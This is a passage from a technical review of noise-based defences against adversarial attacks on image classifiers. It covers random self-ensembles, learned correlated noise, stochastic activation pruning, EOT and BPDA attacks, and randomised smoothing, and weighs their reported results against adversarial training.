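Liu, Cheng and colleagues used this expansion in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2018) to argue that noise limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its loss can change. The argument assumes that the loss is convex, which is untrue of deep networks. It also confuses curvature with steepness, but a loss that rises in a straight line can be steep without having any curvature.

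For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the two are at least related. The trace is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so the noise does penalise large weights, but only weakly. In the earlier example, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and a margin of 0.6, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input raises the average loss from 0.438 to about 0.444. The worst perturbation with a budget of 0.1 raises it to 0.576, so the noise adds less than a twentieth as much loss. The difference grows with the number of inputs, because random changes mostly cancel. This is probably why noisy defences need noise much larger than the perturbations they are meant to resist.

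### The basic algorithm

A typical method with noisy activations works as follows.

1. Take a batch of ordinary labelled images.
2. Run the network forward, adding a new random draw to the activations at each noisy layer.
3. Compute the loss, backpropagate it through the network with the same draws, and update the weights.
4. To classify a new image, run the network $n$ times with new noise each time.
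5. Average the $n$ lists of class probabilities and choose the class with the highest average.

Training with noise takes one forward and one backward pass per weight update, as in ordinary training, whereas adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight of each. The trainer also doesn't have to choose an attack. Khan, Sha and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, object that adversarial training must assume a particular way of making adversarial examples, and may fail against another method or perturbation size. This criticism is fair for FGSM training but less convincing for PGD training, which has held up against many other attacks within the same perturbation budget. However, a network trained for one norm can still be weak under another.

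Averaging ten runs of a noisy network takes about ten times as much computation per prediction as a single run. In a widely used system, this extra computation could eventually exceed what was saved in training. The designer must also choose how strong the noise should be, and the best strength can depend on the attack.

### Where to put the noise, and what shape to give it

Noise can enter at the input, in the activations or in the weights. Randomised smoothing, the method with provable guarantees, adds it to the input. Khan and colleagues put it in the weights by giving each weight its own learned mean and variance and drawing a new set of weights for every prediction. Noise need not be additive. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, drops activations at random.

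Within a layer, the simplest noise is independent between units and has the same variance for every unit. The variance can also differ between units, or the noise can be correlated, so that it tends to push groups of units in the same or opposite directions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, compared all three kinds of noise. They rescaled them to have the same average variance per unit, so that stronger noise alone wouldn't explain a better result. Stronger noise of every kind lowered clean accuracy, and against attacks it helped more in the early convolutional layers than in the later ones. Correlated noise also requires a covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each unit's noise and how the noise in each pair of units varies together. This matrix takes 528 numbers for a layer of 32 units and about 50 million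 for a layer of 10,000.

The designer can set the noise by hand or let the network learn it with the reparameterisation trick. The network draws standard normal noise and multiplies it by adjustable numbers, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. However, noise usually raises the training loss, so gradient descent tends to remove it. Khan and colleagues found that the variances shrank during training, and that the network was then not reliably robust. They imposed a minimum variance and raised it by 0.05 whenever test accuracy stopped improving. Parametric noise injection also learns the strength of its noise, and combines this noise with adversarial training.

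Some methods switch the noise off after training, as dropout normally does and as N-FGSM does with its input noise. The trained network is then deterministic, and attackers can use its gradients as usual. If the noise stays on, the prediction can come from a single run or from the average of several. Averaging makes predictions on clean images more stable, but it also removes some of the randomness that attackers face.

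### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu and colleagues' Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) follows the basic algorithm closely. It adds independent normal noise before every convolutional layer, with the strength set by hand. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they chose a standard deviation of 0.2 at the image and 0.1 at the inner layers. At the image, that is about 51 brightness levels, over six times the usual L-infinity budget.

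The name comes from treating each draw of the noise as a separate network. RSE acts like an ensemble of unlimited size that needs only one set of weights. Liu and colleagues justified training on single draws with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average loss of the separate runs is at least as large as the loss of their averaged prediction. Lowering the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. For example, if two runs assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is about 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51.

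Noise is needed in both training and prediction. When Liu and colleagues added it only at prediction time to a network trained without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20%. When they used it only in training, the network did worse than RSE under weaker attacks. Against weak attacks, averaging 50 runs gave about eight points more accuracy than a single run, with most of the gain coming from the first ten runs. Under very strong attacks, averaging reduced accuracy, presumably because most runs were wrong and a single run could still be right by luck.

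The main test used the Carlini-Wagner attack, modified to account for the noise. A larger constant $c$ makes the attack stronger because it puts more weight on fooling the network relative to keeping the perturbation small. These are the results for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10.

| Value of $c$ | RSE | Adversarial training with FGSM | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 27.00% | 30.38% |
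| 0.03 | 86.06% | 9.81% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 4.13% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 3.69% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 1.44% | 2.19% |

The table's comparison with adversarial training is misleading because the adversarially trained model used single-step examples with perturbations between 0.1 and 0.3, far above the usual 0.031, and did hardly better than a model with no defence. Liu and colleagues also compared RSE with PGD adversarial training, which was slightly more robust but took about ten times as long to train. This result is much more modest, but still attractive for a method that never trains on adversarial examples.

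The perturbations in this test were also small, with an average L2 length of 0.21, less than half the usual L2 budget. They fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time and RSE about 20% of the time. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations about eight times as long as that average. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) lists RSE, on a different network, at 87.5% clean accuracy and 40.0% under PGD at 8/255. All eight adversarially trained defences in the same comparison scored higher under PGD, between 45.6% and 58.7%. The networks and the number of attack steps varied, so small differences mean little, but RSE no longer looked close to the best.

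### Learned correlated noise

Eustratiadis and colleagues proposed WCA-Net, which learns correlated noise and also trains only on clean images. They call correlated noise anisotropic, and noise that is independent between units isotropic. WCA-Net adds noise in just one place, the layer before the final linear classifier, which they narrowed to 32 units for datasets with ten classes. Its scores are

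$$W\big(f(x)+z\big)+b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma),$$

where $f(x)$ is now the list of 32 activations, $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and biases, and $\Sigma$ is the learned covariance matrix.

The design comes from a theorem about two classes. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector. Suppose an attack can shift the noiseless score by at most $\Delta$. The probability of a wrong answer is then the area under a normal curve beyond the decision boundary, and moving the curve by $\Delta$ can change this area by at most $\Delta$ times the curve's greatest height:

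$$P(\text{wrong under attack}) - P(\text{wrong on the clean image}) \le \frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

More noise along $w$ makes the curve flatter and the bound smaller. WCA-Net therefore adds a term to the training loss that rewards large values of $w_i^\top \Sigma w_i$ for each class $i$. It also penalises large weights and variances to stop this term from growing without limit.

The bound limits the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that either is high. Suppose the clean margin is 2 and the attack can lower it by 3. With $s = 1$, the error rate is 2% on the clean image and 84% under attack. With $s = 4$, the rates are 31% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 82 points to 29, but much of that reduction comes from extra mistakes on the clean image. To get both a small gap and good clean accuracy, the network must also learn margins that are large compared with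 the noise and hard for an attacker to shift.

This design puts the most noise in the directions that can change the answer. Preble and colleagues favour nearly the opposite, with little variance across the decision boundary and more in directions irrelevant to the class, so that noise doesn't blur the classes together. There is no settled theory of which noise shape is best.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, WCA-Net's reported clean accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.3% for the undefended network. Its accuracy was 71.4% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, with the attack's gradients averaged over 50 noise draws. Independent noise gave 55.9% under PGD, and noise learned after the weights were frozen gave 41.6%. Averaging ten runs at prediction time, which RSE relies on, slightly lowered WCA-Net's accuracy under attack, to 68.8%.

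WCA-Net's 71.4% is doubtful, partly because it is higher than the 2023 record on RobustBench, which a far larger, adversarially trained network held. The noise alone can't explain the score. If an attacked image makes the noiseless network score a wrong class highest, symmetric noise in the final layer will restore the correct class less than half the time. To reach 71.4%, the noiseless version of WCA-Net must therefore classify at least 43% of the same attacked images correctly, although it was never trained on adversarial examples. A simple check would be to switch off the noise and attack the noiseless network directly.

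The team's own tests of WCA-Net against stronger attacks also give reason for concern. The table shows its accuracy under PGD with 100 random restarts and under Square Attack.

| L-infinity budget | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 restarts | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% |
| Square Attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% |

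At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 22 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD also fell by 20 points at the smallest budget and then barely changed as the budget grew sixteenfold, whereas the accuracy of a truly robust model normally declines steadily. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for gradient masking and concluded that there was none, but they compared black-box and white-box attacks using an attack that changes only a few pixels.

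Square Attack also beat PGD on the undefended network at 1/255, which shouldn't happen, so the two attacks' settings may not have been fully comparable. If the results are correct, WCA-Net's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 49.0%. That would still be a strong result for a network trained only on clean images, but the true figure could be lower because the attack was not designed for this defence.

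## When does noise make a network robust, and when does it only hinder the attacker's search?

Noise makes a network robust when the network classifies very noisy inputs consistently and its prediction is a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise only makes each run's gradient unreliable, the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can usually find them by averaging the gradient over enough runs or getting it some other way.

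### Random changes mostly cancel

In a linear model, random changes to the input mostly cancel, while an attacker's changes add up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the $n = 3{,}072$ weights for a CIFAR-10 image come from a normal distribution, $\|w\|_1$ is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}\,\|w\|_2$, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the score by

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 3072}{\pi}}\;\|w\|_2 \approx 1.39\,\|w\|_2 .$$

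Independent pixel noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically moves the score by $\sigma\|w\|_2$. To move it as far as the attacker can, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.39, which is larger than the pixel range from 0 to 1. Random Self-Ensemble adds strong noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but even this moves the score only about a seventh as far as the attacker can.

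Voting over many noisy runs doesn't make a linear classifier more robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed that the vote gives exactly the same predictions as the classifier without noise. The noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the majority of votes always falls on the side of the boundary where the input started.

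Noise can undo some attacks on deep networks, which aren't linear. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) made adversarial examples with the smallest changes they could find, then altered the images again before classifying them. Random noise, compression and coarser colours worked about equally well, raising accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. These adversarial examples seem to lie where the network's output is unstable. The loss curved about ten times more sharply there than at the original images, so a small random change often restored the right label.

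The attacker in that test did not know about the noise. An attacker who does know can move the image further past the boundary, and doesn't need to know which kind of noise to expect. Dziedzic and Krishnan made examples against Laplace noise and tried them on a network defended with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 92.5% on clean images. With more computation, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

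### How EOT recovers the gradient, and what it costs

Noise also makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, so EOT estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise. Each step of PGD with EOT goes as follows.

1. Run the network $K$ times on the current image, with new noise each time.
2. Backpropagate each run's loss to the image, which gives $K$ gradients, $g_1, \dots, g_K$.
3. Average the gradients.
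4. Take an ordinary PGD step with this average as the gradient.

Let $g$ be the true gradient of the average loss, and let $V = \mathbb{E}\|g_i - g\|^2$ be the expected squared error of a single run. The runs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i - g\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\|g_i - g\|^2 = \frac{V}{K}.$$

The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so making the gradient ten times more accurate takes 100 times as many runs. The total number of gradients is the number of steps multiplied by $K$. An attack with 100 steps and 50 runs per step needs 5,000 gradients, while ordinary PGD needs 100.

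PGD can tolerate a lot of error in the gradient because it uses only the sign of each entry. Suppose the noise in one entry has a standard deviation ten times the entry's true value. A single gradient gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average of 100 gives it 84% of the time. Instead of averaging, the attacker could take 100 small steps, each with new noise. If the true gradient hardly changes along the way, the colour value ends up moving in the right direction about three-quarters of the time, for the same number of gradients. Ordinary PGD therefore gets much of the benefit of EOT without explicit averaging.

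Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found the same thing in practice. They took five defences that earlier reviews had broken with EOT and attacked them again without it, usually with smaller steps. The attacks succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, 200 gradients were enough, whereas the original attack had used 30,000.

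EOT did help against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues tested two targeted attacks on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the input, allowing each attack 1,000 gradients. The attack that averaged ten runs at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the attack that took 1,000 single-run steps. Many published defences apparently weren't random enough for this difference to matter.

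### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed stochastic activation pruning (SAP) for networks that have already finished training. In each layer, SAP draws activations at random, with replacement, and sets any that it never draws to zero. The chance of picking activation $h_j$ on one draw is its share of the layer's total size, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$. After $r$ draws, the activation survives with probability

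$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r ,$$

and SAP divides each survivor by $q_j$ so that its average value stays the same.

For a layer with activations 4, 2, 1 and 1 and four draws, the survival probabilities are 94%, 68%, 41% and 41%. A surviving 1 becomes about 2.4, while a surviving 4 becomes only about 4.3. Large activations are therefore fairly stable, while small ones jump between zero and more than twice their usual value.

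Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack that averaged ten runs per step. They also tested it against adversarial examples made on the same network without SAP. The budgets here are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Budget | No defence | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, examples from the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
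| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The attack that ignored SAP did much more damage than the direct attack, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and attributed it to the direct attack being noisier and needing more computation. They were probably right, but this also means that SAP's high score of 76.7% against the direct attack is weak evidence of robustness.

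In the 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten runs per step and reported that SAP had 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. This looked like a simple success for EOT until two years later, when Dhillon and Carlini, one from each side of the dispute, reported a mistake in the review's version of SAP in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The original SAP averages its predictions over many runs, but the review used single runs. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the review also doubled the number of draws per layer, so fewer activations dropped out and the defence was weaker.

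Against the correct version, the review's attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class less than half the time at a budget of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, so Dhillon and Carlini used that network's gradients. Their new attack, a form of BPDA, ran SAP as usual in the forward pass but left out the pruning in the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

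So the review was right that SAP adds no robustness, but wrong about which attack shows this. Averaging may have failed because $V$ is very large for SAP, where small activations can drop to zero or more than double from run to run. A noisy network that resists EOT may still not be robust. An attacker should also try the gradients of the network with its noise switched off, which take no more computation than those of an ordinary network.

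Dhillon and colleagues had also tried the simplest form of noisy activations, adding Gaussian noise to every activation of the same pretrained network. This gave no robustness, and neither did multiplying the activations by random factors or adding noise to the weights. They could not explain why SAP did better. In hindsight, the most likely reason is that SAP's gradients were harder for an attacker to use.

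### Training with the noise

All of those experiments added noise to a network trained without it. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that such defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks, and that networks are more robust if they are also trained with the noise.

Tests with noisy weights show why adding noise after training is difficult. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy but gave no robustness. At 0.02, accuracy fell to chance. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy and allowed the standard deviation to be raised to 0.07, which improved robustness but somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

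Noisy activations worked considerably better than noisy weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan suggest that this is because activations vary about ten times as much as weights, so a network can tolerate more noise in them. Adding noise before every convolutional layer, as Random Self-Ensemble does, gave the best results. Adding it only to the image or only to the inner layers gave less robustness.

It is less clear how much of this robustness was real. Averaging ten runs per step lowered the noisy network's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further runs had less and less effect. Dziedzic and Krishnan took this to mean the noise was still hiding part of the gradient, so their robustness figures are probably too high.

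The Boundary attack is a black-box attack that starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, using only the predicted class. In a noisy network the boundary shifts between runs, and only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began. The attack failed even after the team made sure that every starting image was misclassified. If noise hinders both black-box and white-box attacks, agreement between their results is only weak evidence against gradient masking.

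### Does training on the noise remove the protection?

Gao and colleagues argue that training on the noise creates a different problem for defences that randomly alter the input. A network that becomes completely invariant to the noise gives the same answer with or without it, so the noise can't be protecting it. In their example, the input is a single number $x$, normally distributed around the label $y = \pm 1$ with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, and the attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

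The table below shows this calculation for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adapted classifier's threshold is 1 instead of 0 to account for the noise's mean.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not adapted | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, adapted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
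| Noise, adapted, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measured robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier adapts to the noise and votes. Robust accuracy, as a share of all inputs, is never higher with noise than without it. Noise seems to help only because it causes errors on many of the inputs where an attack would have changed the answer, and the first measure leaves those inputs out.

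Their experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet followed the same pattern. When each image went through up to six random transformations, fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning, but succeeded much more often afterwards.

This seems to contradict Dziedzic and Krishnan, who found that training with noise was essential, but the two papers measured different things. A network trained without noise misclassifies so many clean images when noise is added that its accuracy under attack can't be high, even if most of its few correct answers stay correct.

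The argument itself also depends on how simple the example is. In the example, the majority vote brings back the undefended classifier because noise doesn't affect a linear boundary. A deep network's boundary isn't linear, so a vote can remove adversarial examples. Suppose a network labels everything around an image correctly, except in a pocket 0.02 wide. An attacker who moves the image into the middle of the pocket fools the network every time. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 across the pocket, the image lands inside it in only about 3% of runs, and the vote is correct. Training with noise can also change which patterns a network relies on, which the example can't show because its single input leaves no other patterns to learn.

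Gao and colleagues accept two exceptions: noise hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries or knows little about the defence, and randomised smoothing still gives valid proofs of robustness.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted several randomised defences into deterministic versions and found that these were no less robust, so the defences' robustness must have come from something other than unpredictability. Unpredictability can also help an attacker who is free to try again. If an altered image fools 10% of runs, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success.

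### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise for averaging, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker being unable to predict anything. It takes any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, and returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose. If that class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

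$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, people usually assume the worst case, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof asks how badly things could go, given only that the base classifier chooses class A with probability $p_A$ around $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs. The base classifier that loses the most from this move is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, and for that classifier the probability of class A falls to

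$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The vote stays with class A as long as this is above one half, which gives the radius. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$. A perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce the probability from 90% to about 69%, and one of length 0.32 can reduce it to 50%, so the certified radius is 0.32. No general formula can guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation there is some base classifier with the same probabilities whose vote would change.

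An L-infinity perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of 1.74, more than five times that radius. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at $\sigma = 0.25$ would require the base classifier to be wrong on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. At $\sigma = 1$, it would need to be right on about 96% of them, but the noise would make the images hard to recognise.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier does well on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier with the same noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training.

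The same theorem could apply to noisy activations if one inner layer is treated as the input. It would then certify a radius in that layer's activations. A guarantee about pixels would also require a bound on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change, and computable bounds for deep networks tend to be very loose.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists their method at 43% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0.

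Much of the improvement since then has come from diffusion models. Diffusion-denoised smoothing, from 2023, adds the noise, removes most of it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured a certified accuracy of 64.4% for this method on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 74.4%.

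Their own method uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The proof still holds if that choice stays constant throughout the certified region, and the second network has to certify that too. These are their results for CIFAR-10.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
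| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

Choosing the noise for each image gives reasonable results at every radius, but a fixed level of 0.5 does slightly better at all but the largest. A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, and the best certified accuracy at that radius is 8.83%. The adversarially trained record holder has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smoothing figure is a guarantee and covers many perturbations outside the L-infinity budget. Still, smoothing with Gaussian noise can't offer a useful guarantee at 8/255.

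### The price of a certificate

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the system estimates it by running the base classifier many times. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

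The number of runs also limits the largest radius the system can certify. Even if all $n$ runs agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives a maximum radius of 0.38 with 100 runs, 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. This limit is why the first row of the CIFAR-10 table drops to zero. Images with a lower $p_A$ need fewer runs to get close to their maximum radius. If $p_A$ is 0.9, 1,000 runs typically certify a radius of about 0.28, and the maximum is 0.32.

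Sun and colleagues used 10,000 runs, which took 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing on a newer GPU and 23 seconds for their own method. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 runs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, though the system abstained 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could make the system abstain by using a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which can't change the answer but can make the vote too close.

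Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of these runs. RRISE, from Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the result of the vote in a single pass. Its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with up to 10,000 runs. After about 100,000 images, it has saved as much computation as its training took. But its guarantee assumes that each new image comes from the same distribution as the images used to calibrate it. Attacked images break this assumption, and an attack could change the second network's answer even where it wouldn't change the vote.

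Lin and colleagues' method approximates how noise spreads through the network, and runs up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The approximation treats most of the network as linear around each image, which is reasonable for very small noise. But smoothing needs large noise, so the method's certificates are only as reliable as the approximation.

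## How do noisy activations compare with adversarial training under each type of attack?

Two experiments from June 2026 compared noise with adversarial training. In both, adversarial training was clearly better against gradient attacks with an L-infinity budget. Noise came closer to adversarial training under an L2 attack and beat it under a Carlini-Wagner attack, although that attack's settings favoured noise. Against query attacks, noise mostly makes the attacker use more queries.

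### Shaped noise on Fashion-MNIST

Preble and colleagues compared adversarial training with noise inside the network. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, and a simple network with three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their method takes the shape of the noise from an attack:

1. Train the network on ordinary images.
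2. Attack the training images and record how much each activation in the second convolutional layer changes.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes and scale it so that the average variance per unit is 2.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on unaltered images.

Suppose a layer has two units, and attacks always push both up or both down by the same amount. Independent noise with a variance of 2 in each unit has a variance of 2 in the direction where the units move together and 2 in the direction where they move apart. The shaped noise puts the full variance of 4 in the direction where they move together, so the later layers learn to ignore the kind of change an attacker would make.

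The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs at an L-infinity budget of 0.16, or about 41 brightness levels. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | No noise | Independent noise, equal variance | Independent noise, variance set per unit | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
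| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

The paper's text gives 55% for correlated noise under AutoPGD at about this budget, but that figure seems to be for a budget of 0.10.

In the direct comparison, which used PGD at a budget of 0.1, adversarial training kept 74% accuracy and correlated noise kept 57%. Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Adversarial training adjusted every layer, while the noise method left the early layers unchanged from ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was also tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on. Both methods lowered clean accuracy, and the drop grew with stronger noise or a larger share of adversarial examples in training.

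A more serious problem is that the attacks may have been too weak against the noisy network. Preble and colleagues describe no averaging over the noise and don't state whether the gradients came from the noisy network or the original one. If they came from the original, the attack was a transfer attack, and a direct attack might do more damage. If they came from the noisy network, EOT might still lower the 57%. The adversarially trained network has no noise to average, so its 74% is probably closer to its true robust accuracy, and the real gap could easily be wider than 17 points.

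The white-box attacks were more effective than Square Attack, as they should be, so the results show no obvious sign of gradient masking. But noise can also hinder Square Attack, so this check is weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic network.

The benefit of correlated noise depends on the layer. In the second layer at a budget of 0.10, correlated noise gave 54% accuracy under AutoPGD and equal-variance noise gave 26%. In the first layer, correlated noise gave 49%, equal-variance noise gave 50%, and independent noise with a separate variance for each unit gave 56%. A covariance matrix may therefore be unnecessary if the noise is added in the right layer.

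The method doesn't need adversarial examples either. Preble and colleagues also derived the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise added. Under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, the Gaussian-noise covariance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% when the covariance came from AutoPGD examples. At 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. A defender could therefore save computation by not running any attack and still get most of the benefit.

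In a repeat of the noise experiments with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, correlated noise again did better than independent noise once its strength was tuned. The best strength was four times as large for attacks of size 8/255 as for 4/255, so the designer has to guess how strong the attacker will be. Adversarial training requires a similar choice of budget. The transformer experiment did not include adversarial training, so the direct comparison comes from one small network and an easy dataset.

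### Input noise on CIFAR-10

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested a wider range of attacks. They used EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to the image, both in training and at prediction time. They added no noise to the inner layers, unlike Random Self-Ensemble, which uses noise of about the same strength on the image.

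They also tried a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours of a similar colour count for more, so the filter smooths out fine texture while keeping edges sharp. For adversarial training they used Fast Adversarial Training, a single-step method with a random start that Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020. All the attacks in the next table had an L-infinity budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

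| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then filter with more passes | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast Adversarial Training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Noise alone lowered clean accuracy by six points and kept only 12.0% accuracy under PGD with EOT. Fast Adversarial Training lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and kept 40.3% accuracy under the same attack. Noise was worse on both measures, which is stronger evidence against it than if it had been worse on one and better on the other.

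The drop in accuracy from the ten-step attack to the EOT attack reflects both averaging and a longer attack, because the EOT attack averaged two runs per step and took 50 steps instead of ten. The adversarially trained network has no noise to average, so its loss of 7.8 points shows the effect of the longer attack. The noisy network lost 13.5 points, more than half of its accuracy. Two runs per step is very little averaging, so the noisy network's remaining accuracy of 12.0% is probably still too high an estimate of its robustness.

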